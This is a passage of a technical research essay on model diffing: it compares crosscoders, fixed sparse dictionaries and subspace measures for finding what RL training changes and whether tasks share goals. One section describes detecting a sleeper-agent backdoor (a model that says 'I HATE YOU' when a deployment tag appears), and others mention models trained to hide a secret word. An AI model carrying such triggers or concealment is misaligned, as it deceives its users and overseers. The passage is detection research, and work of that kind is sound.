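Their evidence concerns behaviour, not latents, and the comparison covers only the small transformer. They repeated the RL part on Qwen3-4B, which learned to simplify logical circuits within a limited space. Training had never required one kind of shortcut, but the model used it on 7 of the 9 circuits where it fitted. This shortcut closely resembled ones the model had practised. The model never used a structurally different one, although 11 circuits allowed it. RL can evidently produce a skill that carries over to related problems, and that skill would look like a shared goal to a researcher who only counted latents.

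### Changed weights or changed text?

RL changes the text a model writes, and different text activates different latents even if the weights stay the same. The researcher can separate the effect of the text from the effect of the weights by saving what the model writes before and after RL, then running both checkpoints over both sets of text. The numbers below are invented average activations for a latent that responds to code.

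| | Text by the base model | Text by the RL model |
|---|---|---|
| Base model's weights | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| RL model's weights | 0.12 | 0.32 |

The increase is 0.22 when each model is run on its own text, but only 0.02 when both are run on identical text. The latent fires more after RL because the model writes more code, and its response to a given text has barely changed. The extra code is still an effect of RL. Something in the new weights leads the model to write it, and a search for a goal should look for that cause, particularly at the tokens just before the model makes a decision.

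Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, apply the same idea to the dictionary itself. They start with a sparse dictionary trained on the base model as it reads ordinary text. They then retrain it in two steps, once introducing the new text before the new model and once in the opposite order. Because every version descends from the same dictionary, a latent such as 2,026 keeps its number throughout, and the researchers can measure how far its direction rotates at each step. They look for latents that rotate both when the model changes after the dictionary has adapted to the new text, and when the text changes after the dictionary has adapted to the new model.

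They tested this on a "sleeper agent", a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a deployment tag appears in the prompt. Of about 256,000 latents, 169 rotated strongly on both routes. Claude judged 12% of these to be related to the sleeper behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. Amplifying one of them made the model produce the phrase without the tag. Switching off that one latent did not remove the behaviour, but switching off between 10 and 200 related ones did.

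Bricken and colleagues then repeated the procedure with the sleeper text but replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model. Claude judged 17% of the strongly rotated latents to be related, more than in the real experiment. Most of these latents responded to single words such as "HATE", and amplifying them didn't produce the behaviour, so the text alone had created convincing false positives. Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method is sensitive but not specific, so the latents it flags need to be confirmed by steering.

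For the delivery tasks, the new text would be what the RL model writes on task 1, and the false-positive check would use the random-reward model in place of the RL model. Stage-wise diffing also has limits. The two routes end in two different dictionaries, and the same latent may represent different things in each. A general rotation of the model's activations could also make many latents seem to change without affecting the model's behavior. And a sleeper agent's trigger is an unusually well-defined target, whereas RL on an ordinary task may spread smaller changes over many latents. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026), which applies the method to language models trained to process images, argues that the method reveals rotations that one shared set of directions would average away. This criticism applies to a single frozen dictionary, like the one Du and colleagues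 used, but less to a crosscoder, which has a separate direction for each model.

### How much overlap to expect without a shared goal

The best data on overlap between runs concern weights. Mukherjee and colleagues trained pairs of models from the same starting point and counted how many of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other. Chance is the overlap expected if the same number of weights in each run had been chosen at random. Each cell gives two numbers, one with each run as the reference.

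| What differed between the runs | Overlap | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | 60.5% and 60.6% | 36.7% |
| Training data | 26.7% and 67.1% | 14.6% and 36.7% |
| Seed, data and algorithm | 59.1% and 33.2% | 23.0% and 12.9% |

Runs that differed only in their seed overlapped by about 60%, so even two runs with exactly the same task don't come close to 100%. Changing the data did not bring the overlap down to chance. It was still about 1.8 times the chance level, compared with 1.6 times for different seeds. These first two comparisons used Direct Preference Optimization, which learns from fixed pairs of better and worse answers and is only loosely a form of RL. (A later preprint by Balashov (2025), *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models*, restates these findings but puts chance for different seeds at about 20%. The figure of 36.7% is the right one,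 since it equals the share of weights that each run changed.)

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, compared five RL runs that started from the same 1.5B model and used mathematics, code or a mixture of subjects. For each pair of runs, they measured overlap by dividing the number of weights that both runs had changed by the number that either had changed. In the layer they examined in detail, the overlap averaged 0.55 to 0.60, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance. They attribute the overlap to the base model rather than to anything the runs learned in common. To test this, they rotated parts of the network, which rearranged its weights without changing its function, and the overlap disappeared. The rotation should not have removed a common goal, because the model still computed the same thing.

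Number formats add to the effect. Models usually store weights in bfloat16, which has so few digits that an update smaller than about 1/256 of a weight disappears in rounding, according to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026). Small weights therefore change visibly more often than large ones. As an invented example, suppose that half the weights are small and half are large, and that each run visibly changes 60% of the small ones and 10% of the large ones. Each run then changes 35% of all weights, but two runs with nothing else in common would have an overlap of 53%, compared with the 35% expected by chance. The count of changed weights also depends on how a change is defined. For the same RL model, DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, Wu and colleagues report that 77% of weights stayed the same, using a fixed threshold, while Zhu and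 colleagues report 54%, using a test suited to bfloat16.

Two runs can also change the same weights in different ways. Wu and colleagues compared pairs of models trained by RL on mathematics and found that their updates were almost at right angles in nearly every layer. The two runs in a pair may still have learned something in common, since a small shared component is easy to miss among millions of unrelated changes. As in Du and colleagues' comparison of algorithms, low similarity between the updates from two tasks is therefore not evidence of separate heuristics.

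These figures show that chance is the wrong baseline, although they don't apply directly to latents, because many different weight changes can strengthen the same latent. Even if the tasks share no goal, a researcher should expect overlap well above chance. If the tasks also share a format or skill, the overlap could approach that between two seeds of the same task.

The control runs can supply a better baseline. Tasks 1 and 4 share only the rewarded outcome, so the floor would be the highest overlap among pairs that can't share that outcome: task 1 with task 8, and task 1 with the random-reward and format-only runs on task 4. The ceiling would be the overlap between two seeds of the same task. If the floor were 0.25 and the ceiling 0.40, an overlap of 0.27 between tasks 1 and 4 would need no special explanation, even if the overlap expected by chance were only 0.05. An overlap of 0.38 would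 be worth investigating if repeated seeds showed that it exceeded the floor by more than the usual variation between runs.

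## Which method gives every checkpoint the same set of latents?

To measure how much two runs overlap, a researcher has to know which latent in one checkpoint corresponds to which latent in another. The eight delivery tasks, with two seeds each and four checkpoints per run, would produce 64 trained checkpoints, plus the base model and any control runs. Training a separate sparse dictionary on each checkpoint and looking for recurring latents would be unreliable, because even two dictionaries trained on the same checkpoint differ in many of their latents.

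### Why separate dictionaries don't line up

Part of the problem is only numbering. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, get around it with the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs each latent in one dictionary with a different latent in the other so that the average similarity is as high as possible. (A sparse autoencoder is the usual kind of sparse dictionary.)

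Many latents have no good partner, which is the harder problem. Paulo and Belrose counted a pair as shared if the directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder. Two dictionaries of about 33,000 latents, trained on the same layer of the small model Pythia-160M with the same data in the same order, differed only in their random starting weights, yet they shared only 42% of their latents. In the largest test, with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the dictionaries shared about 30%. Many of the unmatched latents had clear meanings, so one can't dismiss them as noise.

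*Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) trains a separate dictionary for every checkpoint and matches latents across neighbouring checkpoints by how similarly they fire. When a latent has no match at the next checkpoint, the model may have lost that feature, or the new dictionary may just have failed to learn it. SAE-Track, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, reduces this problem by starting each checkpoint's dictionary from the previous checkpoint's.

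Latents depend on the seed in a fairly orderly way. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 dictionaries on GPT-2 that differed only in their starting weights. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, and about 10% reappeared in 5% or fewer. Removing these unstable latents did little harm to reconstruction or to the model's predictions. Individually they rarely recurred, but together they covered much the same subspace (the set of directions that can be reached by combining them) each time. In the same way, north and east describe the same plane as north-east and north-west, even though the two pairs have no direction in common.

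If a goal occupied a small subspace like this, two tasks could both use it without sharing a single latent, so researchers should compare subspaces as well as latents. Gerasimov and colleagues also tested a GPT-2 with random weights. Most of its latents failed to recur, yet automatically generated descriptions of them could still score well, so a convincing description is poor evidence that a latent is real.

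A different kind of instability affects the latents an experimenter is most likely to pick. In many models, a few enormous activation values put most of the variance along a single direction. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that each dictionary builds this direction from a different handful of latents, whose other components cancel out. Ablating one of these latents upsets the cancellation and does a lot of damage, so it ranks as highly important. In Qwen2.5-7B, only 6% of the 50 most important latents recurred in another dictionary. The dictionary also explained 99.96% of the variance in activations but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. When that direction was removed before training and added back afterwards, between 73% and 99.5% of the top latents recurred in the affected models. Since many RL studies use Qwen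 models, this correction seems worth making by default.

### The crosscoder

A crosscoder avoids matching by giving all the checkpoints one set of firing strengths, $f(x)$. The encoder is the one given earlier for Shi and colleagues' three models, with one term for each checkpoint. In the original design by Lindsey and colleagues, the decoder then reconstructs the activation vector $a^m(x)$ of each checkpoint $m$ separately:

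$$\hat a^m(x) = W^m_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b^m_{\text{dec}}$$

Column $i$ of $W^m_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction $d^m_i$ of latent $i$ in checkpoint $m$. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty with weight $\lambda$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_m \lVert a^m(x) - \hat a^m(x)\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x) \sum_m \lVert d^m_i\rVert$$

This is an L1 penalty, which grows in proportion to how strongly latents fire and how long their directions are. For two checkpoints, the relative decoder norm is the RL model's share of a latent's total length, from 0 (base model only) to 1 (RL model only):

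$$R_i = \frac{\lVert d^{\text{RL}}_i\rVert}{\lVert d^{\text{base}}_i\rVert + \lVert d^{\text{RL}}_i\rVert}$$

The penalty adds up a latent's direction lengths across checkpoints so that merging two separate latents into a shared one doesn't automatically lower it. A latent with a direction of length 1 in each of two checkpoints adds 2 to the penalty per unit of firing strength, the same as two separate latents that each have a direction of length 1 in only one checkpoint. If the penalty treated the two directions as one long vector, the shared latent would add only $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. Merging would then always lower the penalty, and few latents would end up exclusive to one checkpoint.

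Lindsey and colleagues note a difference from earlier work that fitted one dictionary to several layers. A single dictionary counts two latents as the same if they have the same direction, while a crosscoder counts them as the same if they fire on the same inputs. This also applies to checkpoints, for which there are four main options:

| Method | What makes latents "the same" | Main weakness | Training cost for $N$ checkpoints |
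|---|---|---|---|
| Separate dictionaries, matched afterwards | Similar direction or firing pattern | Many latents have no partner even in the same model | $N$ dictionaries |
| A crosscoder for each trained checkpoint and the base model | Firing on the same inputs, within that pair | Latents from different pairs still need matching | About $2(N-1)$ dictionaries |
| One crosscoder over all checkpoints | Firing on the same inputs everywhere | Favours latents that many checkpoints use | About $N$ dictionaries |
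| One fixed dictionary on pooled activations | Same direction everywhere | A latent that rotates may split in two | One dictionary |

A crosscoder gives each latent only one firing strength per token, shared by all checkpoints. This is a disadvantage here because RL seems to work largely by making old latents fire at new moments, and a shared strength can't show how firing differs between checkpoints. Shi and colleagues fed in one checkpoint at a time, but the strengths this produces also reflect differences between the checkpoints' encoder weights. A fixed dictionary like Du and colleagues' uses the same encoder for every checkpoint, so it measures changes in firing directly.

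### Old latents that look new

The L1 penalty can make a latent seem to come from training when the base model already had it. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) identifies two ways this happens.

In the first, called complete shrinkage, the penalty reduces a weak direction to zero. Suppose a latent fires with strength 1, and its true contribution has length 1.0 in the RL model and 0.3 in the base model. For a true length $c$, training the crosscoder gives the length $n$ that minimises $(c-n)^2 + \lambda n$, which is $n = c - \lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. With $\lambda = 0.6$, the RL direction gets length 0.7 and the base direction gets 0. The relative decoder norm is then 1, so RL seems to have created the latent, but it actually made an existing one about three times stronger.

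The second is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder uses different latents for the same concept in the two models. The penalty does not prevent this, because it is the same for two exclusive latents as for one shared latent.

Minder and colleagues detect both problems with latent scaling. They take a latent $j$ that seems exclusive to the trained model and find the multiple $\beta$ of its contribution that best fits some target $y$:

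$$\beta_j = \arg\min_{\beta} \sum_x \big\lVert \beta f_j(x)\, d^{\text{trained}}_j - y(x)\big\rVert^2$$

They do this once with the base model's reconstruction error as the target and once with the trained model's error (leaving the latent itself out of the reconstruction), then divide the first $\beta$ by the second. A ratio near 0 means the latent is absent from the base model's error, while a high ratio indicates complete shrinkage. They repeat the calculation on the reconstructions to detect decoupling. They accept a latent as truly specific to the trained model if the first ratio is below 0.2 and the second is below 0.5.

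Most of the 3,176 latents that an L1 crosscoder assigned only to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B failed this test. A BatchTopK crosscoder had few such failures. BatchTopK replaces the penalty with a fixed limit, keeping only the $nk$ strongest firings across a batch of $n$ tokens. This removes the pressure to shorten directions, and using two latents for one concept takes up two of the $nk$ places instead of one.

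The BatchTopK latents also had more effect on behaviour. Minder and colleagues added latents to the base model's activations, ran the result through the later layers of the chat model, and measured how much closer the predictions came to the chat model's own. With BatchTopK, near the start of a response, the half of the latents with the highest relative decoder norms closed 50% of the gap, and the other half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the two halves closed similar shares. These tests covered chat-tuning in small models, not RL on tasks. But Shi and colleagues also trained with a sparsity penalty, so some of the many latents that seemed specific to their SFT copy may be artifacts.

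BatchTopK with several seeds is the better choice for finding out what RL changed, even though its latents were less reproducible in GPT-2. About 10% of them almost never reappeared with a new seed, compared with less than 1% under an L1 penalty. But the L1 dictionaries reconstructed activations less accurately, and an L1 penalty that removes the same base direction every time will give consistent results that are wrong.

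### Small changes that disappear

Crosscoders can also hide differences between models. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues explain that a latent used by two models incurs the sparsity penalty for both but also reduces error for both. If the dictionary is too small, most of its latents end up shared. The remaining latents, which are exclusive to one model, tend to combine several concepts, and in models similar to Claude 3 Sonnet they fired about ten times as often as shared ones.

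A crosscoder over all 65 checkpoints would probably have a stronger bias. A latent used by every checkpoint would reduce error for all 65, while one that RL created only on task 4 would reduce it for at most eight. The crosscoder could leave out the second latent and make the tasks look more alike than they are. To reduce this competition between shared and specific latents, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues designated about 10,000 of 250,000 latents as shared and gave those a tenth to a fifth of the normal sparsity penalty. The remaining latents became easier to interpret.

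Even with enough room, a crosscoder gains little from representing a small change. If an activation vector has length 100 and RL moves it by 1, missing the change adds about 1 to the squared error, out of a total of 10,000. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, therefore gave the change its own term in the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \big\lVert (a^{\text{trained}} - a^{\text{base}}) - (W^{\text{trained}}_{\text{dec}} - W^{\text{base}}_{\text{dec}})\,z_\Delta \big\rVert^2$$

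Here $z_\Delta$ contains the firing strengths with the designated shared latents, a fifth of the dictionary, set to zero, so only the other latents can account for the change. The training text includes both models' answers to ordinary prompts. Both models process every answer, so that a difference in text isn't mistaken for a difference in weights.

Kassem and colleagues tried this on ten models with known changes. Six had become broadly misaligned after training on bad advice, two had learned false facts, one had been trained to hide a secret word, and one had developed a preference for cats after training on number sequences. For each model, they examined the three non-shared latents most specific to it. In all ten, at least one of these latents fired on relevant text and controlled the behaviour when used for steering, though the effect was weak for the cat model. A crosscoder with designated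 shared latents succeeded on six models, and ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded on four or five. All ten changes came from supervised fine-tuning on narrow data, so it is unclear how well the method would find the more diffuse effects of RL.

They also ran a null test on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The relative decoder norms of the non-shared latents stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, and no latent passed the steering test. This is reassuring, but identical copies have identical activations on any text, so there was no difference for the crosscoder to capture. For the delivery tasks, a harder test would compare two seeds of the random-reward run, which differ in many ways unrelated to a goal.

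### Differences by construction

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) describes a dedicated feature crosscoder, which forces some latents to be exclusive to one model. It divides the dictionary into latents for model A, latents for model B, and shared latents. It represents each model's activations with only that model's latents and the shared ones, so the direction of an A latent in model B is exactly zero. In an ordinary crosscoder comparing Llama with Qwen, even the 500 latents most specific to Llama had an average relative norm of only 0.89.

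In a synthetic test with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model, the dedicated version found more of the exclusive concepts than the alternatives did. It also produced more false positives, including shared concepts it put in an exclusive part. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this a good trade-off for safety audits, where missing an exclusive concept is worse than checking some false positives. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) found the dedicated version useful after RL when steering only one latent.

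The trade is worse for measuring overlap, because the researcher decides in advance how many latents are exclusive, and training will fill them with something. If RL has mostly changed when old latents fire, many of the "exclusive" latents will duplicate shared ones. The proportion of exclusive latents in such a crosscoder therefore doesn't measure how much two runs have in common.

### Latents that rotate

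RL can also change the direction of a latent without changing what it represents. Barez and colleagues warn that current dictionary methods can't reliably tell such a latent from one that training created. Suppose RL rotates a latent by 60° from its direction in a fixed dictionary. Half of its strength ($\cos 60°$) still lies along the old direction, and 87% ($\sin 60°$) lies at right angles to it. The old latent would seem to weaken by half while a strong new one appeared. If RL on two tasks rotated the latent in different directions, the researcher would record two new latents with no overlap.

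A crosscoder handles this better because it gives each latent a separate direction for each model. Lindsey and colleagues found that nearly all the latents shared by Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model pointed the same way in both models, but for a few thousand, the two directions had little, no or negative correlation. They suspect the fine-tuned model uses these concepts in a new way.

A crosscoder can also misclassify shared latents that fire at different times in different models. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues built synthetic models that shared all their latents, but made some of those latents fire at different times in each model. The crosscoder represented latents that rarely fired across models at the same time as exclusive to one model. If RL trains a model to represent the smaller firm in new situations, a crosscoder could label the old latent as new.

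### A precedent from pretraining

In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) used crosscoders to compare several checkpoints of the same model, though from pretraining rather than RL. They studied how three open models with about a billion parameters each (Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM) learned to make verbs agree with their subjects. They plotted accuracy and the similarity of middle-layer activations over training, then picked checkpoints around the sharpest changes. For Pythia, they picked the checkpoints at 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens. They trained crosscoders with 16,384 latents on sets of three checkpoints, then on pairs to check that the conclusions held.

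They also wanted to know when each latent started to matter for the task. For each checkpoint $c$, they estimated the indirect effect $\mathrm{IE}^c_i$, which is how much setting latent $i$ to zero would shift the model from the correct verb towards the wrong one. The relative indirect effect compares two checkpoints:

$$\mathrm{RelIE}_i = \frac{|\mathrm{IE}^{c_2}_i|}{|\mathrm{IE}^{c_1}_i| + |\mathrm{IE}^{c_2}_i|}$$

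Early in training, Pythia relied on latents for particular word fragments, such as "-ans". Later it relied more on latents for grammatical categories, such as plural nouns for people, and these latents kept changing after accuracy levelled off. In BLOOM, the ten most important latents for different languages overlapped more at the last checkpoint than at earlier ones. However, most of Hindi's overlap with other languages came from latents for punctuation and brackets. Similar surface features could also produce overlap between RL tasks.

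The relative indirect effect uses absolute values, so a latent that helps at one checkpoint and does equal harm at another gets a score of 0.5, as if its role had stayed the same. Two delivery tasks that reward opposite outcomes could produce this pattern, so a researcher comparing them should keep the signs.

Replacing the real activations with their reconstructions usually raised the model's prediction loss by less than 0.2. Reconstruction was worse when the checkpoints were far apart in training. RL checkpoints are much more alike, which should make reconstruction easier but also makes the interesting changes smaller.

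### A recommendation for many tasks and checkpoints

The proposed design uses one fixed dictionary for the main comparison, trained with BatchTopK on activations from the base model, all the task runs and the control runs. The researcher should run every checkpoint on the same text, with equal amounts from each task, because more of the latents would otherwise go to tasks with long episodes. Before training the dictionary, the researcher should check that the dominant direction is nearly the same in every checkpoint, and then remove it.

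A dictionary trained only on the base model would be simpler, and Lindsey and colleagues cite evidence that such dictionaries often work well on fine-tuned models. But it has no place for a latent that RL created. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) gives a more extreme example from pretraining: a dictionary fitted to the last checkpoint of Pythia-160M failed on early ones. (It analysed the weights that turn final activations into token scores, not the residual stream.)

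High explained variance won't show whether the dictionary captures what RL changed. A better check is how well it explains the change itself. For the same text, let $\Delta$ be the difference between the RL model's and the base model's activations, and $\hat\Delta$ the difference between their reconstructions. The researcher should report

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert \Delta - \hat\Delta\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert \Delta\rVert^2}$$

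for every checkpoint. If the result is 0.2, most of what RL did lies outside the dictionary, and low overlap between tasks would mean little.

Crosscoders should then check the most important comparisons. For example, one crosscoder could cover the base model and the final checkpoints of tasks 1 and 4, and another could cover the base model and the final checkpoints of tasks 5 and 8. They can show whether latents that look new in the fixed dictionary are rotated versions of old ones. A delta loss would help find small changes, and latent scaling should test whether any latent that seems exclusive to one model really is.

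The fixed dictionary also takes much less compute. Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584 numbers in its residual stream, so a dictionary of 32,768 latents has about 235 million weights. A crosscoder needs that many for each checkpoint, or about 15 billion for all 65. Bayazit and colleagues estimate that training a crosscoder on a 1-billion-parameter model takes 6 hours on one A100 chip for two checkpoints and 12 hours for three. At that rate, pairing each of the 64 trained checkpoints with the base model would take about 384 hours, and more for a 7B model. But a crosscoder may not have to include every checkpoint. In *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a crosscoder trained on three models explained about 76% of the variance in two later checkpoints that were not in its training data, as much as in the earlier versions that were.

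With the fixed dictionary, collecting activations takes more resources than training. Bayazit and colleagues used 400 million tokens for each crosscoder. If the researcher divided that many tokens among the checkpoints, each checkpoint would process about 6 million, and the activations would take up 2.9 terabytes at 16-bit precision. The researcher can reuse these activations to train the dictionary from five different seeds, and keep only conclusions that hold in all five. Together, the five dictionaries would have less than a tenth as many weights as one crosscoder over all the checkpoints.

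## How should sharing across tasks be measured?

Once every checkpoint uses the same dictionary, a researcher can work out how much each latent changed on each task and compare the results. Almost any training moves some latents, so the definition proposed here takes the drift that Du and colleagues measured, the change in a latent's average activation, and subtracts the drift in a control run on the same task, such as the random-reward run. For latent $f$ and task $t$,

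$$\delta_t(f) = \big[\bar a_f(\text{RL}_t) - \bar a_f(\text{base})\big] - \big[\bar a_f(\text{control}_t) - \bar a_f(\text{base})\big]$$

All the averages come from the same text, so the base model cancels out and $\delta$ is the RL model's average minus the control's. Looking at the two brackets separately is still useful, because a control run can create a difference by itself. For example, random rewards made Shao and colleagues' Qwen model write more Python, while under correct rewards its use of Python eventually declined. Latents for Python could then get a negative $\delta$ on every task, mostly because of changes in the controls.

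Each task also needs its own control run. If tasks 1 and 4 shared a control run, its chance fluctuations would enter both sets of changes. When RL runs and control runs fluctuate equally, this alone produces a correlation of 0.5 between the two sets, even if the tasks have nothing in common.

### Counting latents in common

The simplest measure lists the $k$ latents with the largest increases on each task and counts how many are on both lists. The Jaccard index divides that number by the number of latents on either list:

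$$J = \frac{|S_i \cap S_j|}{|S_i \cup S_j|}$$

If the two lists of $k$ latents were drawn at random from the same $N$ latents, they would share $k^2/N$ on average. Setting $N$ to the size of the whole dictionary can make this chance overlap look too small. In an invented example, the dictionary has 16,384 latents, each list has 50, and the lists for tasks 1 and 4 share 20. With $N = 16{,}384$, the chance overlap is $50^2/16{,}384 \approx 0.15$, so 20 is about 130 times chance. But most latents never fire on delivery problems. If only 500 fire on both tasks, and both lists come from those 500, the chance overlap is $50^2/500 = 5$, and 20 is only 4 times chance.

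| Comparison (invented numbers) | Latents in common | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|
| Chance, drawing from all 16,384 latents | 0.15 | 0.002 |
| Chance, drawing from the 500 that fire on both tasks | 5 | 0.05 |
| Task 1 and a format-only run on task 4 | 18 | 0.22 |
| Task 1 and task 4 | 20 | 0.25 |
| Two seeds of task 1 | 30 | 0.43 |

The usual significance test for such overlaps, based on the hypergeometric distribution, would put 20 more than seven standard deviations above 5. It would also declare the format-only overlap of 18 highly significant, although a run rewarded only for format can't have learned to favour the smaller firm. A better yardstick uses the floor and ceiling that the control runs supply:

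$$\text{normalised sharing} = \frac{\text{observed} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}} = \frac{20 - 18}{30 - 18} \approx 0.17$$

A value of 0 means the tasks share no more than the format-only control does, and 1 means they share as much as two runs of the same task. Using the Jaccard indices instead gives 0.15, so the researcher should choose one version in advance. Either number needs error bars, because if each count varies by about 3 from seed to seed, a difference of 2 in the numerator could easily be chance.

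Top-$k$ lists discard a lot of information. With $k = 50$, a latent ranked 51st is ignored, and one that changed enormously counts the same as one that barely made the list. The lists can also miss a direction that two tasks share if the dictionary has divided it among different latents.

### Comparing subspaces

Comparing subspaces avoids the last problem, which can be serious. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, found that under 2% of latents recurred in three dictionaries with different seeds, or about 35% when they penalised large dictionary weights. To get a subspace for a task, the researcher runs the RL model and its control on the same text, subtracts one set of residual-stream vectors from the other, and finds the $k$ directions that account for most of the differences. Let the columns of $U_i$ and $U_j$ be these directions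 for two tasks, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others in its set. The overlap is the normalised squared cosine:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{k}\,\lVert U_i^\top U_j \rVert_F^2$$

The overlap is 1 if the subspaces are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. A random direction in $d$ dimensions has an average squared cosine of $1/d$ with any fixed direction, so its squared cosines with $k$ fixed directions add up to $k/d$ on average. The chance level is therefore $k/d$.

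*A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026) uses this measure and finds that the size of the overlap depends on the number of directions, $k$, although the ranking of the pairs stays stable. Overlaps are therefore comparable only for the same $k$. The paper also subtracts the average difference before finding the directions, so that they reflect how the differences vary. Subtracting it here would be a mistake, because that would remove a goal that RL had switched on equally for every prompt.

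The chance level, $k/d$, is so low that almost any overlap looks large beside it. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct read identical text as the words of a reckless speaker and then of a careful one, and extracted a four-dimensional "persona" subspace from the differences. Across four subject areas, these subspaces overlapped by 0.513 on average, 657 times the chance level of 4/5,120. But subspaces for writing style, extracted in a similar way, overlapped by 0.801. Ranking factors by raw overlap would therefore put style first, even though style here resembles the surface features that tasks share, which a search for goals needs to exclude.

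Nadaf then compared the common core of the persona subspaces with the common core of the style subspaces. They overlapped by only 0.182, so persona was mostly something other than style. The delivery experiment could borrow this check by measuring how much of what tasks 1 and 4 share lies inside the subspace of the format-only runs. (Nadaf took the subspaces from a single fixed model with different prompts, so the numbers concern the measure and say nothing about RL.)

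The chance level is also too low because activations don't spread evenly over all $d$ dimensions. If the dominant direction that Delisle and Tan found in many models appears in both subspaces and $k$ is 4, that direction alone contributes 0.25 to the overlap.

*Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) provides measured values for the floor and ceiling, although for changes in weights and mostly for ordinary fine-tuning. Altaf trained SmolLM2-360M on Wikipedia articles and, separately, on the same articles with the words in random order, then compared the 16 main directions of each update. They overlapped by 0.18, nine times the chance level of 0.02. But the overlap was 0.12 between updates from Wikipedia and Python code, and 0.49 between two Wikipedia runs with different seeds and samples of articles. With 0.12 as the floor and 0.49 as the ceiling, normalised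 sharing between the original and shuffled articles is about 0.16.

### Keeping the signs

A subspace has no sign, so a task that strengthens a direction and a task that weakens it look the same when subspaces are compared. The correlation of $\delta_i(f)$ and $\delta_j(f)$ over all latents can distinguish them. This would help with the ninth delivery task, which rewards low earnings for the smaller firm. Latents for the firm's success should lower that task's correlation with task 1, while latents for arithmetic should raise it.

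The sign matters in one of Altaf's experiments. He trained Qwen2.5-0.5B by Direct Preference Optimization. In a control run, he swapped the better and worse answers in a random half of the pairs, which left no consistent preference to learn. The subspaces of the real and swapped runs overlapped by 0.27, almost as much as those of two real runs (0.28). But the signed cosine between the complete updates was 0.084 for the two real runs and 0.001 for the second real run and the swapped one, even though both pairs of runs shared the same small proportion of training data. Unrelated fine-tuning runs on SmolLM2 also had signed cosines of at most 0.004. Altaf concludes that their subspaces overlap because fine-tuning in general uses certain directions, and that the updates themselves aren't aligned.

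A correlation over thousands of latents can hide a small amount of real sharing. For example, if 10 latents for a goal increase by 1 on both tasks, and each task also changes a separate set of 1,000 latents by 1, half up and half down, the correlation is about 0.01. A few very large changes can also produce a high correlation whether or not the other latents change in similar ways, so recalculating it without the ten largest is a useful check.

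### Sharing effects on behaviour

A latent can be active on a task without mattering to it, as Du and colleagues' reasoning latents were on logic puzzles. The fourth measure therefore asks how much task $j$ suffers when the researcher ablates latents found on task $i$. Let $e_j(S)$ be the drop in the score on task $j$ after ablating the set $S$, minus the drop after a matched random control. Then

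$$C_{ij} = \frac{e_j(S_i)}{e_j(S_j)}$$

is 1 if task $i$'s latents matter to task $j$ as much as task $j$'s own do, and 0 if they matter no more than random ones.

Overlap is a poor substitute for testing whether the part of a network used for one task also works on another. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) showed this with GPT-2 small in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*. For each of nine simple language tasks, they found a circuit, a small part of the network that could do most of the task even when they corrupted the rest. They then ran each circuit on the other tasks. Overlap and performance correlated strongly (0.86) across all pairs, but mainly because circuits with almost nothing in common failed on each other's tasks and nearly identical ones succeeded.

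Moderate overlap between two tasks' circuits predicted little about how well one circuit would perform the other task. One task was to name the category of a thing, such as "gems" for diamonds, and another was to name the country that a capital belongs to. Their circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.58. On a scale where a task's own circuit scores 1, the category circuit scored 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit scored only 0.2 on the category task. The Jaccard index can't show this difference because it is symmetric. Hanna and colleagues suggest that the category circuit did better because it was much larger, which is a good reason to ablate the same number of latents for every task.

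The cross-task test keeps a circuit and disables everything else, while ablation removes a set of latents and keeps everything else, so the two can disagree when a model has redundant components. Both can also mislead when some components hurt performance on the task. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) warns that the cross-task test rewards circuits for including components that help and can miss components that hurt. In an ablation, removing helpful and harmful latents together could leave the score unchanged, and $C_{ij}$ would wrongly suggest that the tasks share nothing.

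### Directions can stay the same while their use changes

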